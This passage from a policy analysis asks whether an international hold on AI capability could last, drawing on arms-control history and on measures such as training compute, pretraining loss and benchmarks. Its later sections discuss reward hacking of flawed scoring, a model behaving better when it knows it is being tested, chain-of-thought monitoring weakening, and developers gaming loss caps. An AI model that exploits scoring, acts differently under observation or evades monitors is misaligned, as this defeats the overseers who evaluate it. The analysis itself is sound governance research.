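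The test limit lasted 14 years without ratification, under four American presidents. The United States left the Iran agreement after less than three years, even though the UN Security Council had endorsed it. Legal form cannot explain the difference, because the Senate had approved neither in that time. The test limit applied the same restriction to both sides and was a small burden on each. Under the Iran agreement, the two sides made different kinds of concessions. Iran had shipped away uranium that took years to replace, while an American president could restore sanctions with a signature. The American threat to punish cheating with sanctions also lost much of its force once the United States had restored them when Iran had not cheated.

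In November 2024 Iran offered to stop adding to its 60% stock, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran defies international pressure, increasing its stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium* (2024) reported that inspectors had seen it begin preparing to do so. This would have been a new ceiling at a much more dangerous level. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) objected that the cap would not lengthen breakout time, because Iran could keep producing uranium enriched to nearly 20% and installing advanced centrifuges. The work figures support this objection, since 92% of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 20%. The IAEA's board censured Iran that month, and the offer did not result in a cap.

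### War and an uncounted stockpile

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, beginning a 12-day war in which the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The fighting ended that year's talks between Washington and Tehran (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, 2026). In September the UN sanctions lifted in 2015 came back into force under the agreement's procedure for restoring them. The IAEA and Iran had meanwhile agreed on a way to resume inspections at the bombed sites, but Iran cancelled that arrangement after the agency's board passed a resolution in November asking for full cooperation and information on the stockpile (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

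A second and larger war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities two days after a round of talks in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), a ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach agreement on the nuclear programme and the sanctions. They missed the 17 August deadline.

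The main obstacle has been Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Each bomb would need about 114 more units of enrichment work, which the 5,060 centrifuges permitted in 2015 could do in nine days. Bombing may have destroyed the machines needed for this, but nobody outside Iran can say where all the uranium is. The IAEA told its board in June 2026 that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", as the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported. In its report of 1 September, the agency still relied on the June 2025 figure and said it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*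 (2026).

The draft June memorandum required Iran at least to dilute the uranium, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Dilution would help, because making a bomb from 3.67% uranium takes nearly 13 times as much further enrichment work as making one from 60% uranium. But diluting all 440.9 kilograms to 3.67% with natural uranium would produce almost nine tonnes, more than forty times what the 2015 agreement allowed Iran to keep. To meet that limit, Iran would have to dilute the uranium much further or send most of it abroad, and the head of its security council has ruled out sending it abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

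The talks were still stalled over the stockpile in late November. On 6 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said diplomacy was still possible but that Iran did not trust the United States. Even if the two governments agree on a new ceiling, inspectors will first have to find and measure uranium they last accounted for before the 2025 war.

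## What comparisons across many agreements find

The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement gave inspectors more access than most arms limits allow, yet the United States left it within three years. The Washington treaty had no inspectors and lasted more than thirteen years. Two such different cases cannot show how much inspection matters, so several researchers have compared dozens of agreements. They record a few features of each agreement and judge whether it worked. Most of these agreements are bans or limits on use, which are not much like a capability hold.

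### Military value against horror

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the present. They built on two models by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both thought a weapon's effectiveness was the most important factor in whether states will regulate it. Scharre and Lamberth asked whether states want a limit and whether they can keep it.

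States want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but governments keep them because nothing else has the same military effect. Chemical weapons are useful too, since soldiers in gas masks see, breathe and shoot badly, but most governments have decided that this advantage doesn't justify the suffering or the likely retaliation. A weapon can also count as horrible because it threatens the political order or could start an arms race. Battleships and missile defences are horrible in this broader sense, and advanced AI might be too.

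A limit is feasible if the line is clear, the parties are able to comply, they can see whether others comply, and only a few states need to take part. The ability to comply is easy to overlook. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War avoiding attacks on cities. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed. A company could similarly break a capability hold by accident if it misjudged how capable a new model would be.

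Complete bans have mostly held better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Limits on bombing and submarine warfare permitted some targets and forbade others, and they failed in war. The American and Soviet treaties had complicated rules but held better. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the treaties having only two parties and applying in peacetime. An agreement's legal status made little difference to whether it held. In the shorter version of their study, Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's analysis of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. This fits the repeated game, though Morrow studied conduct in battle and a hold would restrain development in peacetime.

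Comparisons across many agreements also cover limits on weapons that nobody has used yet. Armies give up these weapons more easily because they don't depend on them, but negotiators can seldom predict how the technology will develop. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by prohibiting lasers designed to blind, whatever their power. A capability hold can't do the same, because it restricts how capable AI is, and general-purpose AI has no single intended use.

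### The limits most like a hold

Scharre and Lamberth assess 44 attempts at arms control. They judge that 24 at least mostly succeeded, six failed, three were short-lived and three collapsed after the Cold War. The other eight had mixed or unknown results.

The record looks worse for the four entries that capped the amount of a weapon but let its owners keep using it.

| Limit | Verdict in 2022 |
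|---|---|
| Navies, 1922 to 1936 | Short-lived |
| Missile defences, from 1972 | Successful in the Cold War, then collapsed |
| Strategic nuclear weapons, five agreements from 1972 | Successful |
| Conventional forces in Europe, from the 1990s | Collapsed |

New START, the last of the five strategic agreements, expired in February 2026 without a successor, so all four kinds of cap have now ended. But supporters of a capability hold want it to end eventually. The naval limits lasted more than thirteen years and the missile defence limit thirty, which might be ample for a hold meant to give safety research more time. It is fair to call the naval treaty short-lived because it was meant to prevent naval races permanently, but that would be the wrong standard for a temporary hold.

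The list also omits three of the closest precedents: the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, the Iran agreement and the recombinant DNA halt. The test limit and the DNA halt held for as long as their supporters needed them, so including them would improve the list's record of success.

Many of the verdicts are open to argument, and someone applying a stricter standard to the same facts could reach different verdicts on several agreements. Scharre and Lamberth call the Biological Weapons Convention generally successful with some exceptions, although one exception was the huge Soviet programme. They give the ban on cluster munitions the same verdict, but write elsewhere that it has done less well than the ban on land mines. They also rate the entry on nuclear tests "generally successful", though it includes the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force.

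### How much checking treaties contain

Researchers at Uppsala University have built a larger database of arms control agreements made since 1817, described in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026 about 60 specialists and students spent two days analysing it for lessons about AI. Their results are quick, preliminary analyses published as short articles.

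Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements by how compliance is checked. At the top level, an independent body checks it. Below that, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The paper found that the largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight at all. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

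The team concludes that verified compliance has been dying out for thirty years. The figures do show that governments have almost stopped making new agreements of this kind, but many older inspections continue. The IAEA still carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. The 1990s were also an exceptional decade, just after the Cold War, so some decline was likely. Naval attachés could count battleships without any treaty giving them the right, so the 40% figure does not mean that nobody was watching.

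A second study, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including how far inspectors can go and whether inspections happen automatically, using weights the researchers chose themselves. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, while the Open Skies treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, scored 36.5. The study attributes the highest scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow could each demand as much access as they gave. That doesn't explain the Iran agreement, which ranked fourth although only Iran had to accept the inspections.

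The four highest-scoring agreements were START I, New START, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Iran agreement. None is still in force. The treaties that keep weapons out of Antarctica and nuclear weapons off the seabed scored below 18 and are still in force. Governments insist on inspection when a rival has a strong reason to cheat, and few have ever wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, so these cases don't show that inspection shortens a treaty's life.

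Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, found a similar pattern, in which agreements without verification tended to last longer. As a master's thesis, it deserves less weight than the other studies. It measures how long agreements last, not whether they were followed, so a treaty that restrains nobody could count as a success.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined who carries out inspections under 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time, whereas in larger treaties an international body inspects about 47% of the time. All ten clauses in the sample that protect satellites and similar surveillance from interference come from treaties between two states. The United States and China would have plenty of precedents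 for a hold between themselves, but would need to change the design if many other countries joined.

The fourth study, *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), examined why states sign treaties and then fail to ratify them. It found no statistically significant relationship between failure to ratify and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether a treaty had two parties or many. If anything, states were slightly more likely to ratify treaties with more verification. The team suspects that domestic politics matters most, but bases this on other research and on individual cases, such as the two-thirds majority that treaties need in the US Senate. Ratification is also an imperfect guide to restraint, since both superpowers observed the 150-kiloton limit for 14 years without ratifying the treaty that set it.

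### Leaving a treaty and finishing one

Earlier treaties offer little help in writing a rule for when a capability hold should end. Finke examined the exit terms of eight sets of agreements, including the Washington and ABM treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the agreements protecting the ozone layer. None specifies a test for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose. The exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early.

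Finke therefore compares several conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. The grades below are his own judgements.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
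| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed date for raising the limit is simple and familiar, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safer, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Tying the change to progress in safety would track the risk most closely, but nobody yet agrees on how much progress would be enough. Finke proposes imposing the limit first and settling the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover AI systems acting against human wishes, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

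He takes the idea from the ozone agreements. In 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them to research but set no binding limits, and they agreed on limits later. His plan reverses the order because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. The recombinant DNA halt, which is not among his eight cases, is a closer precedent because the biologists stopped first and settled the rules afterwards.

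The plan only postpones the hardest bargaining. An extension needs the parties' agreement, so a government that wanted out of the limit could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Finke also assumes a cap on training compute, but capability would keep rising under that cap as algorithms became more efficient. His agreement would slow AI development, but it would hold capability steady only if the parties kept lowering the cap.

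Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement suddenly obtaining enough chips to catch up with its members. The fastest construction of a major AI data centre took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). The ABM Treaty required six months and the Washington treaty two years. These figures show which notice periods governments have usually accepted, and those may not be the ones that work.

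*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) makes a good argument for longer notice. In theory, an exit clause encourages states to join because they can leave if conditions change, and a long notice period stops others from leaving suddenly to gain an advantage. Notice works like early detection in the repeated game, but only if the departing country cannot do most of its preparation before the notice expires. Under a capability hold, a company might lawfully build data centres and collect training data for four months, then begin training the day the limit lifted.

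Making exit harder does not necessarily make a limit last longer. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) compares six agreements, mostly on nuclear weapons, and finds that the more flexible ones were more resilient. The six were chosen for variety and the study is described as a "first cut", so the finding is only suggestive. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country could reach the frontier, partly because of the relative success of the Washington treaty, but that treaty had an exit clause, which Japan used.

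### Technologies that people left unused

People have also held back technologies without any treaty. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the organisation. They cover nuclear power, geoengineering (proposals to cool the planet, for example by spreading particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight), and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates of what people gave up by holding technologies back.

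| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Public opposition, accidents and political decisions |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards |

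The estimates are very rough. In the summary of the case studies, the estimated annual cost of restricting nuclear power is tens of billions of dollars in some countries, well above the figure in the table.

Regulators and ethics boards kept their restrictions partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Restricting use also slowed development. Nuclear plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but this stopped around 1970, when opposition and regulation reduced construction. A capability hold would not slow development in this way, because companies would still use, sell and learn from the systems below the limit.

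The main reason to doubt these cases, as AI Impacts points out, is that it's unclear who could have collected the money. The world might gain trillions from a cooler climate, but no company could charge for it, whereas an AI company can charge for a better model. None of the three cases involved a military rival, and Heninger was looking for examples of restraint when he chose them. The cases do show that social disapproval can stop a technology for decades, though the disapproval can disappear quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

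Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology. They include decisions by a single country or company, coordinated restraint and limits that outsiders imposed. He rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to advanced AI, but calls the ratings subjective and says many cases need much more investigation. A list this long makes it hard to argue that people always build whatever they can, but it can't show how often they hold back, because nobody has made a matching list of the technologies they went on to build.

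### Reasoning from nuclear weapons

Writers on AI governance turn to nuclear history more than to most other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. Some cover the first years of nuclear technology, and others cover strategy, international institutions or domestic safety rules. Many critics dismiss the comparison because AI is software, has a wide range of civilian uses and comes mainly from private companies.

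Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows what to avoid. The usual example of what to avoid is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve the American lead.

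This is a sound defence of using nuclear history to generate ideas, but estimating whether a capability hold would last requires the cases to be alike in the ways that matter. The review can't settle how useful the analogy is for that purpose, because Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. That would exclude any writers who looked at the same history and found nothing to recommend. She also reports that some of the writers she included warn that a single history can't show what would otherwise have happened.

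### The agreements that never happened

Scharre and Lamberth's list of 44 attempts omits the Baruch Plan and the failed Geneva naval conference of 1927. It includes one proposed ban on submarines that never took effect, but databases of agreements generally leave out negotiations that produced no agreement, which makes limits look easier to achieve than they are.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that of 100 pairs of rivals, 20 could easily limit a weapon and 80 would find it hard. Of the easy pairs, 15 sign an agreement, and 12 of those agreements last. Of the hard pairs, 4 sign, and 1 of those agreements lasts. In total, 13 of the 19 agreements last, or 68%. But a hard pair that signs has only a 25% chance of success, and one that has not yet begun to negotiate has about a 1% chance of reaching an agreement that lasts. If the United States and China are a hard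 pair, they can learn very little from the 68%.

Researchers can reduce this problem by counting proposals as well as treaties. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* compiles a dataset of all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect. But the dataset can't include proposals that officials dropped before making them public.

Agreements also influence one another. Negotiators of the ban on cluster munitions followed the example of the ban on land mines, and each American and Soviet treaty on strategic weapons built on earlier ones. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia responded by abandoning START II. A sample of 128 related agreements therefore contains less information than 128 independent ones. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent agreements by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,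 where *m* is the number of agreements in each related group and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.5, the 128 agreements would provide only about as much information as 28 independent ones.

### Where theory and the comparisons differ

The comparisons match theory most closely on the temptation to cheat. Limits have lasted more often when the weapon was of little value, so that states had less to gain by cheating. But limits on valuable weapons can last too. The superpowers capped their strategic nuclear weapons for decades, since a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between them.

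The comparisons seem to conflict with theory on verification, since many unverified agreements have lasted and several of the best-verified ones have ended. Most of the conflict disappears because the theory requires that rivals be able to see a breach by some means, not necessarily inspection. None of these studies measures how visible the limited items were. The evidence on relative position is thinner, but the symmetry of the American and Soviet treaties and the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan suggest that a limit needs terms each side can tolerate.

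Some of the findings concern the difficulty of getting many states to join and the power of a legislature to reject an agreement, both of which the simple models leave out. Breakout time is central to the theory, but none of the comparisons records how long a party would have needed to pass the forbidden level, or whether it could have kept its advantage once caught.

There is also a tension between making rules adaptable and keeping them simple. In theory, the parties should be able to amend the terms as technology changes, and *The Irreversibility Paradox* gives this some support. But Scharre and Lamberth favour a simple line that everyone can recognise, which is easiest to draw around a complete ban. Drafters of a capability hold would have to set a limit partway up a scale, explain it to rivals and move it as methods improved, all of which would require a reliable way to measure what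 an AI system can do.

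## Whether AI capability can be measured well enough to cap

The Washington treaty limited battleship guns to a calibre of sixteen inches. Anyone with access to a gun could measure its calibre, and sixteen inches meant the same thing in 1936 as in 1922. A hold on AI capability would need a comparable measure. The main candidates are the amount of computing used to train a model, the model's pretraining loss, and its scores on capability tests.

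Developers normally publish results to show what a model can do, so they try to make the numbers look impressive. A hold requires evidence of what a model cannot do, and using any of these measures as a limit would give developers a reason to understate their results.

### Training compute

During training, a model performs about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token of text (a word or piece of a word). Two of the six operations go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor can check such a figure against the hardware. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

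A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before starting it, so a regulator can forbid the run in advance. Officials deciding which virus experiments fell under the gain-of-function pause had no comparably definite measure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for extra safety duties, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. At least one draft AI treaty also relies on compute thresholds.

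A fixed cap leaks because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year, so that developers can reach the same capability each year with a sixth of the compute. Suppose a treaty cuts the largest permitted training run to a hundredth of its former size. Developers get back to the old level of capability after *t* years, where

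6^*t* = 100, so *t* = ln 100 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 2.6

They would need 4.2 years with a threefold yearly gain and two years with a tenfold gain. To stop capability from rising, the parties would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its previous value every year. A cap that began at 10²⁶ operations would be below 5 × 10²³ after three years.

The sixfold figure could be too high or too low, because it assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. Some methods may work only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that if much of the progress depends on such methods, progress might be much slower once runs could no longer grow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), observes in *An Alien Mind* that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. But a cap on individual runs would leave companies free to spend the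 rest of their compute on experiments. It would also give them a strong reason to look for efficiency gains, much as the 10,000-ton limit encouraged designers to fit more speed and armament into each cruiser.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and a cap at 10²⁶ would not have stopped them. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10²⁶, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. Since June, Anthropic has asked for the legal thresholds to be lowered to 10²⁵. That would bring more of its own models under the rules, so the request is not obviously self-serving.

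The disclosure also shows that only people with access to the records can count compute. Outsiders had typically overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and their estimates were less accurate than those foreign naval attachés made of battleships.

A cap must also specify which operations to count. A company may use much more compute on experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning than on the pretraining run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit all the compute that companies use to improve AI. Capability should rise more slowly under this limit than under a cap on single runs, because experiments to improve efficiency would also count towards the total. However, it is hard to decide which activities improve AI. Their definition treats doubtful cases as capability work and ignores activities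 that need little compute. They note that counting all the compute an AI company uses would be simpler and harder to evade, but would leave no separate allowance for safety research.

### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

A cap on pretraining loss would avoid much of the problem of efficiency gains. If a company finds a better way to pretrain a model with the same compute, the loss falls, and the company moves closer to the limit.

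A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over text the model has not seen. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, with each limit lasting until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Loss would also provide a scale for the mandatory "safety bars" for continued development that he had called for in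 September, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

Pachocki chose loss for several reasons. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and, unlike scores on most tests, doesn't reach a maximum. A fall in loss may warn of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which training may become riskier. He gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

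Pretraining loss has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, excluding the company's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

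The rate of progress greatly affects how long companies would have before reaching a limit. In November OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. If companies agreed to stop at 0.70, OpenAI would take nearly a year and a half to get there at the old rate but only about two and a half months at the new one. The companies would have that long to agree on what a monitoring milestone means and to reach it.

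It is unclear whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong forum commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and extra compute at once. The data partly support this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it himself.

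Anthropic's curve is a rough comparison. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for Anthropic's best unreleased model in November, a rate of about 0.043 a year. These rates use only the endpoints, but the rate roughly doubled, which is far less than a sevenfold jump, so much of the acceleration may have been particular to OpenAI.

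The two companies' losses can't be compared directly because each company measures its models on its own text, and OpenAI's text comes from its own codebase. The companies may also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model has a total loss of 800 on a passage of 1,000 tokens, or 0.80 per token. If another model divides the same passage into 900 longer tokens and predicts it equally well, its loss is 0.89 per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference, but a common limit would still require testing every model on the same text, and no developer could have trained on it.

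Even with a common scale, someone would have to choose where to set the cap. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's estimate for 0.68 to 0.70 is an informed guess based on one company's past models.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its losses and published Anthropic's in return. He regards loss as an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. His evidence compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report these figures:

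| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

OpenAI used heavy reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and they scored 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A capability hold needs an upper bound on capability, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give only a lower bound.

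He also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They normally make smaller adjustments to a model's parameters towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, but they could change that schedule. They could also add other training goals alongside text prediction, or leave the model poorly adapted to the format of the test text. These changes wouldn't necessarily harm the model's performance after reinforcement learning. Customers never see the loss, so a high one wouldn't hurt the company. The changes might also have ordinary technical justifications, so cheating would be hard to prove.

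Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could substitute one kind of training for another. A company that has reached the limit could take a permitted base model, perhaps a smaller and cheaper one, and give it much more reinforcement learning. It could also move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit would not count it. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

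More reinforcement learning might also make models less safe. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks with automatic scoring. If a task's scoring has a flaw, a model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, and more intense training strengthens the habit. Stronger base models, by contrast, seem to learn good behaviour more easily. In automated audits of four models that went through the same later training process, the misbehaviour scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (the smallest), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

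This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being tested, which may explain why it behaved better.

OpenAI instead fears becoming less able to monitor its models. It monitors them largely by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering, so abilities that depend on this reasoning are at least partly open to inspection. But better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, and Pachocki says OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". A limit on loss would directly restrict the growth of unwritten reasoning. Kaplan accepts that unwritten reasoning makes monitoring harder but expects the AI models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

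The choice between them depends partly on whether reasoning that people cannot read is more dangerous than the bad habits models learn from flawed scoring. Neither company has published enough to settle this. Either way, the scores of o3 and GPT-4.5 are enough to support Kaplan's case against using loss as the only limit.

### Tests of what a model can do

Tests come closest to measuring what a hold is meant to restrain. Developers run them on finished models, so the results reflect the combined effects of compute, efficiency and reinforcement learning. But most tests remain informative for only a few years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

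The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to get round this by combining many tests of different difficulty. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the simplest version, a model of ability *θ* passes a test item of difficulty *d* with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *d*))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty passes half the time. One more unit of ability raises the pass rate from 50% to 73%, which is easy to detect. For a model already four units above the difficulty, another unit raises the pass rate only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, or it loses precision for the strongest models, which are the ones a limit would apply to.

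The version in Kaplan's comparison also depends on Anthropic. It draws on roughly 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. A treaty could not rely on OpenAI or a Chinese company accepting a score that a competitor calculates from private tests.

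METR uses another scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes human professionals. METR's original analysis found that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months, and more recently it has doubled about every four months. By November 2026, METR was reporting that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

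The original tasks had become too easy for the models, so METR added much longer ones, for which it had to estimate how long people would need. It also added tasks without clear right answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed tests for METR employees, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The central question is how far progress on work that a computer can check carries over to work that needs judgement. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can score the answers. Tests that mostly cover such work may overstate how useful a model is for research, but adding tasks that need more judgement makes the results depend on human graders, who may disagree.

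*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used METR's data to test how much uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at four months per doubling. METR's data are therefore better for estimating how fast capability is growing than for determining whether a model has reached a particular level, which a hold would require.

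The measures also give different dates for when progress accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in Epoch's own index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. The trend in OpenAI's loss changes in February 2026, with no matching change in Epoch's index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use long outputs. Until someone explains the mismatch, a government couldn't convert a limit on loss into a limit on test scores.

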